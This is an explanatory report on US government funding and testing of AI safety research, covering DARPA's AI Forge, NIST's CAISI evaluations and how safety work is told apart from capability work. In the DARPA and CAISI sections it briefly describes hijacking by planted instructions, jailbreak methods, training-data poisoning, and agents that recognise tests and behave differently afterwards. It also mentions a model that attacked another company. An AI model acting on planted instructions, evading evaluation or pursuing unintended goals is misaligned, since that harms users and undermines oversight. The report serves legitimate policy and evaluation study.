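The interpretability challenges go beyond the Explainable AI programme. A map that highlights part of a picture shows that this part mattered, but DARPA wants to know which mechanism inside the model produced the decision and what it will do under stress. Researchers can begin to investigate this on NSF's shared service by copying internal values from one run of a model to another. DARPA also warns that automatic explanations could be "fluent but unfaithful", which would lead people to trust a system too much. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers more readily when these came with explanations, which suggests that the danger is real.

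The fifth interpretability challenge fits the heading poorly. It concerns ways to check AI's scientific work when no human expert can easily do so. DARPA also wants to improve the AI systems that do this work, which is at least partly capability research.

DARPA uses the term "AI control" for techniques that make AI systems "reliably execute human intent". Broadly, this means people should be able to state what they want, set limits on what a system does, correct it quickly and keep meaningful oversight as systems become more capable. The agency says a system can end up with the wrong goal either because its designers described the goal badly or because it learned something that works in training but fails in a new situation.

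Some of this is close to the concerns of researchers who worry about advanced AI. DARPA tells applicants to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, because it may have learned to pursue something other than what its operators want. It adds that capable agents can learn to recognise a test, so good behaviour during an evaluation may not predict behaviour afterwards. But DARPA defines control more broadly than these researchers do, to include ordinary reliability, so a university could win funding in this area for work that has little to do with losing control of a powerful system.

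The robustness challenges extend the work of GARD and TrojAI to much larger systems. Companies train language models on more internet text than anyone can inspect. According to DARPA, a small and constant number of manipulated files may be enough to plant a hidden weakness. The agency therefore asks for ways to limit how much suspect data can affect a model, and for tests that reveal a weakness even when the bad data cannot be found.

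### How AI Forge chooses projects

The first step for universities was a DARPA request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), with a deadline of 22 June. Each university had to send a single reply, approved by a senior officer, that ranked the three areas by interest and stated whether it could sign a government subcontract within 30 days. The programme's web page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses.

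Those universities became part of a "forum" that also includes companies and agencies. The non-profit Riverside Research administers it, and the software company GovSignals runs its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 institutions, from MIT and West Point to small regional universities. The government sponsors include IARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command.

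In each cycle, Riverside Research publishes a call and universities reply with five-page summaries. A governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-lead, picks some of the teams for a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning team, which then has 12 months to produce a result and demonstrate it to the council. Marge's plan is to start a new cycle every six months. NSF may take that long to review a single proposal.

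In the first cycle, each university could submit one proposal, addressing one challenge. The lead researcher had to be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Other foreign researchers could join if the government approved them before Pitch Day. National laboratories could not take part. Teams normally have to release their results under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

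DARPA initially described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, but according to GovSignals the cap for the first cycle is $1.5 million, including overheads. The cap does not cover computing, but the companies contribute computing power and credits for using their models, so cost should not be an obstacle. However, access through a company's cloud service may not include access to a model's internals, which several of the interpretability challenges require.

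In October 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced an agreement with NSF to work together on research. The department's release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the first areas of joint interest. It does not give the number of years the sum covers or each agency's share. The agreement is a framework for cooperation, not an award. The full amount would fund 26 projects at the first cycle's cap.

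DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by late November. GovSignals' *AI Forge* listed the first cycle as closed in late August, when the forum's site showed no active projects. On 25 November the site still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule, so the programme may be running late.

The council has meanwhile changed the agenda. For the second cycle, GovSignals lists nine challenges in four areas, down from 15 challenges. The new area, AI assurance, covers checking scientific results that exceed human expertise and maintaining evidence that a system is fit for a particular mission as conditions change. The council also added a challenge under AI control on controlling AI that does research and development by itself. Revising the agenda every six months keeps it close to the technology, but a university team that failed in the first cycle and spent the summer improving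 its proposal may find that its challenge has been dropped or reworded.

### What military sponsors bring and what they leave out

Defence agencies are good at turning a vague worry into a measurable task. Whether a model is safe to use is too broad a question for an experiment, but TrojAI's teams could work on whether anyone had tampered with a particular model, and NIST could score their answers. The tests often outlast the programme. For example, GARD's software and photographs remain available to researchers who never had a DARPA contract. Defence agencies' interest in the subject has also lasted. NSF's safety programme closed after two rounds, while DARPA has kept opening new programmes on reliable and secure AI since 2017, under presidents of both parties.

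Funding is steadier for the field than for any one team, because a researcher whose programme ends has to propose work that fits the next programme manager's idea. AI Forge's 12-month projects are shorter than most doctorates, which leaves little time for slow work such as developing a theory of why neural networks generalise from their training data to new cases.

The mission also affects what counts as a problem. One of AI Forge's robustness challenges concerns systems that continue to learn in the field, where an enemy could feed them false data. DARPA "takes the position" that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, so a researcher can get funding to make these systems harder to corrupt, but not to ask whether a weapon should keep learning after testing. According to NSF, the programme is based on the idea that research of this kind can speed the adoption of AI by industry and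 federal agencies. Even a correct finding that an agency should not adopt a system would be awkward for such a sponsor.

The companies' role raises a similar difficulty, because they helped to choose the 15 challenges and DARPA tells them that taking part lets them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. Yochai Benkler objected to this kind of arrangement when Amazon joined NSF's fairness programme, and DARPA's programme involves more companies and gives them a larger role in setting the questions. DARPA can reply that only these companies have the models, so research without them would be about weaker systems. That is a good reason to involve them, but not to let them help decide what must be proved about a safe system.

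Some safety researchers welcome the programme anyway. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which reposted Marge's invitation on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that bringing government, universities and companies together is a crucial step in getting alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend, into military systems. The military will use AI in any case, and it would be better if those systems were reliable. Others may refuse to make weapons work better, and the limits on foreign researchers will exclude or discourage some who are willing.

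None of these programmes gives much attention to AI's effects on people outside the armed forces, because studying them hardly fits a military mission. Civilians may still benefit from the technical work, for instance if research on image recognition for drones makes hospital scanners harder to fool. But the military may keep its red teams' findings secret, since a published list of weaknesses would help an enemy. Civilian users of similar systems may therefore never learn of those weaknesses.

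## Measurement and testing research at the standards institute

Much of NIST's AI research is about how to tell whether a system is accurate, fair, secure or safe. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, for example, research teams wrote software to detect tampering with AI models, and NIST supplied the test models and scored the results. Since 2023 a small centre at NIST, now called CAISI, has tested the most advanced commercial models.

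### Why a measurement laboratory studies AI

Congress set up the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It maintains the national standards for quantities such as mass and time, and sells samples of known composition so that laboratories can check their equipment. Two hospitals can compare a patient's cholesterol readings partly because each can check its machine with the same kind of sample. NIST does not regulate companies, and manufacturers use most of its standards because their customers want figures they can trust.

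Buyers of AI have little like this. One developer may report that its chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests and another may report 95%, but buyers cannot meaningfully compare the two figures if each company wrote its own requests.

To measure such a property, researchers first have to define it as something they can count. For example, they might choose how often a chatbot refuses requests for help with a serious crime when the user disguises them in a particular way. They then write the requests, the disguises and a rule for grading the answers. Finally, they estimate how wrong the result could be.

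Some of the error is chance. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, and the questions are a fair sample of all the questions the researchers could have asked, the standard error of the score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA-Diamond, a common test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. A model that gets 90% of them right has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so another model that scores 91% may be no better. More questions would reduce this error, but they would not fix errors that arise because the model saw the questions during training, or because the grading rule counted a vague, useless answer as dangerous help. Those errors are harder to find, and much of the research goes into finding them.

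### Bias and the Risk Management Framework

NIST was testing face recognition long before it had a centre for AI. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen. For a December 2019 report, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Many algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces.

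NIST reported false matches and missed matches separately in its tests of face recognition algorithms because the two errors have different consequences. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in, while a missed match only inconveniences the owner. Some algorithms developed in Asian countries had similar false match rates for Asian and white faces. This suggests that developers could narrow the gap between groups by using more varied training data, though NIST had not tested this experimentally.

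In a 2022 report on bias, NIST argued that such statistical gaps are only part of the problem. Testing the software alone will miss bias that comes from institutions, such as a hospital that has always given some groups less care, and from people who misread a system's output or trust it too much.

The AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide that Congress ordered in the National AI Initiative Act, applies this broader view to AI in general. According to NIST, a trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. The list covers questions from ELSI, safety and security research.

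NIST divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital might want software that predicts which patients will get worse overnight. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the software. Under "map", it works out who will use the predictions and whom a mistake could hurt. Under "measure", it checks the error rate on its own patients, overall and by group. Under "manage", it responds to the risk by fixing the software, limiting its use or refusing to buy it.

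NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A single limit could hardly suit both a music recommender and a ventilator, but without one a company can carry out all four of the framework's functions and still release a dangerous product. The framework is most useful to organisations that already want to be careful. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

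### The AI Safety Institute and its grants

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Its job was to develop tests for advanced models, write voluntary guidance and work with similar bodies abroad, such as Britain's. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release.

On 14 December 2023, when the institute was only weeks old, the leaders of the House Science Committee, the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, joined colleagues from both parties in writing to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to raise concerns about its funding plans. They had learned that NIST intended to fund AI safety research at outside organisations. It had published no call for proposals and had not explained how it would choose the recipients. Press reports named the RAND Corporation,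 a policy research organisation that had taken money from Open Philanthropy, as a likely partner.

The lawmakers also criticised AI safety research itself. They wrote that its findings were often "self-referential", that experts in other subjects had not tested them enough, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold the field to the scientific standards it applied elsewhere. In response, NIST told the press that it was considering a competitive process.

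The procedural complaint was sound. An agency that picks a recipient privately cannot know who else could have done the work, and in a small field with a few large donors the likely candidates tend to know each other. An open call would have dealt with most of this. The complaint about quality is harder to act on. Safety researchers did disagree about definitions, but agreeing on definitions is one purpose of measurement research, and NIST could not have waited for the field to settle them first. The institute never had enough money to be a major funder of outside research. NSF and NIST had promised twice its annual budget to a single university institute, TRAILS.

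### From safety institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institute had issued only voluntary guidance, which did not bind developers, but Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," according to The Daily Signal.

The centre kept much of its old work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort to write it into law, says the two versions had "many of the same functions", as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports. But the subjects changed, and CAISI now compares American AI systems with those of rival countries, tracks how widely people use foreign systems, and looks for security weaknesses and foreign influence in them. Research on how an American chatbot affects its users' mental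 health fits this list much less easily than a search for hidden weaknesses in a Chinese model.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI should concentrate on standards, which he called NIST's strength. CAISI had already published its best-known evaluation.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, CAISI reported on R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that it had built with universities and other agencies.

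The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to obey planted instructions |
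| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading ones |

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. An agent asked to summarise the inbox might then send the user's password to the attacker. CAISI ran these attacks in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who rewords a forbidden request to get past the model's safeguards.

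The jailbreaking result is the most convincing. CAISI gave both rates, and a gap of 86 points is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size. But CAISI used one common technique, and a determined attacker would try several, so the American models' 8% probably understates their weakness. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because it is a ratio. If the American agents obeyed 1% of planted instructions, DeepSeek's obeyed 12%, which a bank might be able to guard against. If the rates were 5% and 60%, DeepSeek's agent would be too unsafe to connect to a bank account.

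The comparisons also involve different models. According to iHLS, a technology news site, V3.1 represents DeepSeek on performance and R1-0528 on security, while the American model that cost less was GPT-5-mini. A company choosing one model for one job therefore cannot assume that the results for performance, security and cost all apply to the same model. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models itself instead of using online services. That keeps government data out of China and makes the test easier to repeat, but an online service may add filters that the downloaded model lacks.

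Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support this claim for software and hacking tasks, but the two sides did about equally well on science and general knowledge, according to iHLS. The narratives test looked only for the Chinese government's claims, so it could not show whether American models repeat claims from other sources.

Later evaluations show how much the results of such a test depend on its details. CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly. In its assessment of a third Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers can get round its safeguards,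 however well these resist cleverly worded prompts. This limit also applies to the DeepSeek study, and users can get round the safeguards of OpenAI's gpt-oss in the same way.

### Tests that models have not seen

In May 2026 CAISI evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that no developer could have trained on. One of those two was PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built and keeps private. The scores below come from CAISI.

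| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private software tasks) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |

DeepSeek's model is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 points behind on the private one, PortBench. One explanation is that models learn the answers to public tests, since the problems and discussions of them are widely available online. Another is that PortBench is harder, and hard tests separate strong models from weaker ones. The scores do not show which explanation is right. The smaller OpenAI model's score fell by 32 points from the public test to the private one, and DeepSeek's fell by 30, so the cause is not peculiar to Chinese developers.

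Because PortBench is private, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes, such as a question with the wrong answer. They have to trust CAISI's staff, which they would not have to do with a public benchmark.

### Agreements with developers and research on agents

CAISI can download Chinese models without permission, but it needs developers' consent to access unreleased American ones. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five agreements allow testing before and after release.

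*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often gave it versions with some or all safeguards removed. This is the right way to learn how a model could help a spy or a terrorist, because safeguards may fail and a refusal doesn't show what the model can do. Some tests take place on classified systems, and experts from other agencies take part. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could withdraw.

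CAISI also works on AI agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because they take actions. In January 2025 the institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and British colleagues attacked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one the team designed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Running only the existing attacks, once each, would have understated the risk.

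CAISI still describes hijacking as a key area of its work. It has since started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help agents from different companies work together securely, and it has also drafted advice on running automated benchmarks. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will pass an agent that made a serious mistake while booking it, such as sending the traveller's passport details to the wrong site.

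### The end of publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order giving the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, a leading role in reviewing advanced models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify for review, and developers may submit those models before release. The order also calls for classified tests of AI's hacking ability.

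Within days the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible and work alongside the NSA, and said CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

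It makes sense to keep some results secret, because a report showing exactly which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. But most of what CAISI had published was comparative scores and general methods, which are most useful when public, since other laboratories can then check the tests for errors and buyers can use the scores.

According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, the centre had stopped publishing its research by November and had no permanent leader. The White House had fired one director in April within days of his hiring, and his successor had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. The government had also renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

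Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, a claim also reported in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. The arrangement would do the most damage to CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models, because readers have little reason to trust a comparison that one side's government can edit.

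### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's budget slides list the current figure as $11 million. The Associated Press says $10 million is about an eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, which would make the British budget about $80 million.

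The administration has asked for more money for CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request for $28 million in fiscal year 2027 to pay for tests related to hacking and to chemical and biological threats, and for studies of Chinese models. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI would grow while the measurement scientists around it lost funding. The increase cannot take effect while the government runs on a stopgap law.

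The main argument for a bigger budget, which Kratsios made to the House Science Committee in July 2026, is that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in private companies, and the centre needs money to bring them in for "tours of duty". Obernolte thinks the budget should be closer to $100 million a year. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

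Few people in Congress openly argue for keeping CAISI small, but there are reasons to hesitate over a tenfold increase. The NSA now does some of the same testing, and nobody has said clearly which agency is responsible for what. Companies are also hiring outside evaluators, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if they do. One answer is that a company can limit what its hired evaluators see or stop using them. That is a reason to strengthen CAISI only if the centre is free to report what it finds, which more money would not guarantee.

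### H.R. 9363

No law establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rename, shrink or close it. In 2024 Congress considered bills to make the institute permanent but passed none. The House version would have created a centre to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Democratic staff told FedScoop that the House and Senate bills differed most in how much they focused on safety and misuse.

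Obernolte tried again in June 2026 with a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal year 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. He and his colleagues then split the draft into separate bills. The CAISI part became H.R. 9363, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June with one Democratic and three other Republican sponsors. Its official title refers to leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems but omits the 2024 words about robustness and safety.

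The House Science Committee approved the bill a week later by 29 votes to 0. According to the committee, members added work on standards for agents, research on explainability and interpretability, and a requirement to track how far AI systems are doing AI research on their own. These amendments restored some of the safety research that the bill's title no longer mentions. A proposal to assess AI's risks to children was withdrawn.

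The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know what the centre would need. Lofgren would have supported it. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the sum should perhaps be even higher, but that he did not want to endanger the bill. Even with a $100 million authorisation, the appropriations committees would have decided how much money the centre received.

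By mid-September the House had not voted on H.R. 9363 or any of the related bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill for a vote in December. The Senate would also have to pass that bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

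## How safety research is told apart from capability research

The House Science Committee added interpretability research, the study of how models reach their answers, to the bill that would make CAISI permanent. Most people would call this safety research, but engineers can also use its findings to make models more capable. The same is true of much of the other research that agencies fund for safety.

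Officials and researchers have at least four ways to tell safety research from capability research. They can look at its stated purpose, its subject, the category its sponsor puts it in, or its measured effect on AI systems. The answers often differ, as three hypothetical projects show. In a fairness audit, researchers check whether a bank's AI system turns down more creditworthy applicants from one racial group than from another. In a defence project, researchers try to stop people from fooling a model with altered pictures or deceptive prompts. In an instruction project, researchers train a chatbot to follow users' requests more closely.

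### What the researchers say, and what they study

A project's stated purpose is the easiest thing to check. The auditors want to expose unequal treatment, so theirs is ELSI research, and the team building the defence wants to stop attackers, so theirs is security research. The instruction project could count as capability or safety research. A company might honestly describe it as a way to make a more useful chatbot, while a university team applying for safety funding might just as honestly call it alignment research, since an AI system that misunderstands people can be dangerous.

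An applicant can easily describe capability research as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. It describes three ways this happens: people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher produces is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers word their grant applications to please funders who care about safety. The paper does not count such applications, so its account of the incentives is plausible but does not show how often people act on them.

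Purpose still matters because it affects what researchers do when results conflict. If a training method makes a chatbot more popular but also more willing to help a poisoner, a team trying to make the chatbot safe has a reason to stop using the method, while a team trying to make it popular may never check for the problem.

Judging by subject works well for the fairness audit, which is about how a bank treats people, but less well for the work on defences and instructions. Ren and colleagues collected the usual arguments on both sides of each field and called all of them "dubious". One side of the debate over defences says that resisting attack is separate from intelligence, just as surviving a poison doesn't make a person smarter. The other says that handling difficult inputs is a large part of intelligence. In the debate over instructions, one side cites King Midas, who got exactly what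 he asked for and regretted it. The other replies that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please them makes it smarter.

Ren and colleagues want measurement to replace such arguments. But someone must first decide which tests count as safety tests, and that decision also depends on argument. Their study includes GPQA, a science test that CAISI uses to compare models' capabilities, among its safety tests because some researchers use it to study how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do.

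### The sponsor's category

An agency's label for a project determines who funds it, but sometimes little else. The fairness audit would have suited NSF's programme with Amazon, and the national plans put fairness under Strategy 3, which covers ethical, legal and societal implications. But one of the projects NSF chose for its safety programme, by UCLA and the University of Illinois, also aimed to "prevent bias and discrimination", according to NSF's summary.

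NSF's safety programme did not fund research on protecting systems from adversaries, so it excluded the defence project outright. DARPA's GARD programme existed to fund such research. The instruction project could probably fit AI Forge because DARPA defines AI control broadly, but a rule about capability would have been an obstacle in NSF's safety programme.

### NSF's rule

In its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF ruled out proposals whose safety gains would come "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". It gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric.

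Under the rule, whether a project qualifies depends on how it improves safety. Suppose a team trains a self-driving car's vision system on ten times as many pictures. The car hits fewer things, but only because it has become better at its ordinary job of recognising what it sees, so the project does not qualify. Teaching the same system to notice when it is looking at something unfamiliar and to slow down would qualify, because it makes the car safer even if the car gets no better at recognising things.

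Because of the word "primarily," the rule excludes only projects that are mainly about improving performance. A team may still improve performance along the way, as the Augusta University researcher did when his method for checking neural networks also predicted a robot's movements more accurately.

Some first-round winners clearly count as safety research. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's project is to detect data unlike anything in training, which is almost the same as the example above. Others are harder to classify. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina are designing a system that lets autonomous machines learn and adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles, which would make a car both safer and more capable.

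Reviewers had to decide whether a project was safety research before anyone had done the work. NSF added four review criteria, one for each section it required in a proposal, to its usual two, but none covered how the project would affect ordinary performance. Reviewers were therefore mostly judging whether an applicant could explain convincingly how the project would improve safety. This was still of some use, since a team without such an explanation would have found the safety plan hard to write.

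### The balance between safety and capability

The rule resembles an idea already circulating among AI safety researchers. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an Alignment Forum post, announced the call after what it described as a year of negotiation, and said that NSF had excluded research with "high capabilities externalities". The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to judging whether a project reduces the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI.

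A capabilities externality is a gain in general ability that comes as a side effect of safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two hypothetical attempts to improve a model's score on a safety test. The first produces a model that scores higher on the test but is no more capable, while the second produces one that is better on both measures. The first is the clearer success, because a more capable system makes fewer stupid mistakes but is also more useful to criminals and harder to control.

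They therefore propose judging a project by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability. They suggest that researchers test how much their method improves a safety measure and how much it improves ordinary performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. They also supply a questionnaire for researchers to fill in when writing safety papers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika sometimes speak of a ratio of safety to capability, but the two have no common unit. It is easier to ask how much safer the system would have become anyway:

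extra safety = Δs − k × Δc

Here Δs is the gain on the safety test, Δc is the gain in ordinary performance, and k is how much the safety score usually rises with each point of performance. Suppose that among ordinary image-recognition models, each point of accuracy brings half a point on a test of spotting unfamiliar images. A method that adds 2 points of accuracy and 6 on the test improves safety by 5 points more than the accuracy gain alone would, while one that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 on the test adds nothing extra. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot real image models in much this way and find that some methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs beat the trend.

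Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections. Some researchers say that certain dangers appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers must build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on meanwhile, and that other people will build the capable systems anyway. Later developments support this reply, since the most advanced models now come from companies, and the companies in AI Forge are offering university teams access to them. Some laboratories say they must race ahead because their motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that a lasting lead is doubtful and that the money might do more good in safety research. They partly accept the last objection, that safety work can create false confidence and so lead companies to release models too early.

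### One score from many tests

Researchers can apply the idea to a single method fairly easily by testing a model before and after using it. Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks and Mazeika, asked more broadly how far differences in models' general capability explain differences in their safety scores.

They began with 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the scores on a common scale, with an average of 0 and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements in a few. It finds the weights w that make the weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model. The total is the model's capability score:

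capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, so models that were good at one of these tests were usually good at the others.

The last step is to compare the capability score with each safety test, using Spearman's correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. It is 1 if both scores put them in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly reversed, and around 0 if there is no connection. With no ties, the formula is:

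ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's rank on one score and its rank on the other.

Here is an invented example with five models and only two ordinary tests, which happen to agree perfectly:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Following instructions | Refusing disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | −2 | 50% | 60% |
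| B | 50% | 35% | −1 | 55% | 85% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 0 | 70% | 40% |
| D | 70% | 65% | 1 | 65% | 75% |
| E | 80% | 80% | 2 | 80% | 50% |

On the instruction test, only C and D are out of order, each by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company could raise its score on this test just by building a bigger model. On the refusal test, Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3, so building a bigger model would not be a reliable way to raise the score and might lower it.

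The real results for tests close to the three projects look like this:

| Project | Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit | Discrim-Eval: whether decisions on loans or transplants change with a person's age, sex or race | 0.33 |
| | BBQ, questions with too little information to answer | −0.37 |
| | BBQ, questions with enough information | 0.77 |
| Defence | ANLI: trick questions collected in advance | 0.82 |
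| | TAP: a second AI model keeps rewriting a forbidden request | −0.43 |
| | GCG: a computed string of text added to a forbidden request | −0.28 |
| Instructions | MT-Bench: answers to 80 conversations, graded by AI | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena: users vote between two anonymous answers | 0.62 |

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench follows general capability about as closely as another capability test would. Across all the areas they studied, about half the safety tests were highly correlated with capability.

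By this measure the instruction project looks like capability research, how the defence is classified depends on the attack, and the fairness audit does not look like capability research if the auditors choose their test well. They could easily choose badly, as the two versions of BBQ show. Its questions touch on stereotypes, for example by asking which of two people, one old and one young, could not work a phone. In the first version the text doesn't give the answer, so the correct response is that nobody knows, and a biased model guesses. The second version adds the answer to the text, so it mostly tests reading. BBQ includes the second version only for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, companies such as Google DeepMind have reported scores on it as safety results.

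How a test is scored can affect whether it measures safety or capability. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, meaning whether the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. One common measure of error, the Brier score, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. It is a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model, but between models it mostly shows which one is more accurate.

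### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation across models describes a test, not the project a funder has to judge. For example, a team could use MT-Bench to study why a chatbot ignores a user's safety instructions, which might have nothing to do with making the model smarter. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. A test of whether a chatbot's answers contain an even number of words would probably have a correlation near zero, but it wouldn't measure safety.

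With 26 models, chance also affects the correlation. Even if there were no real connection, it would typically land about 0.2 away from zero, and further if several of the models came from the same developer. The difference between 0.33 and the 0.40 cut-off is therefore not very informative, though the much larger difference between 0.33 and 0.79 probably is.

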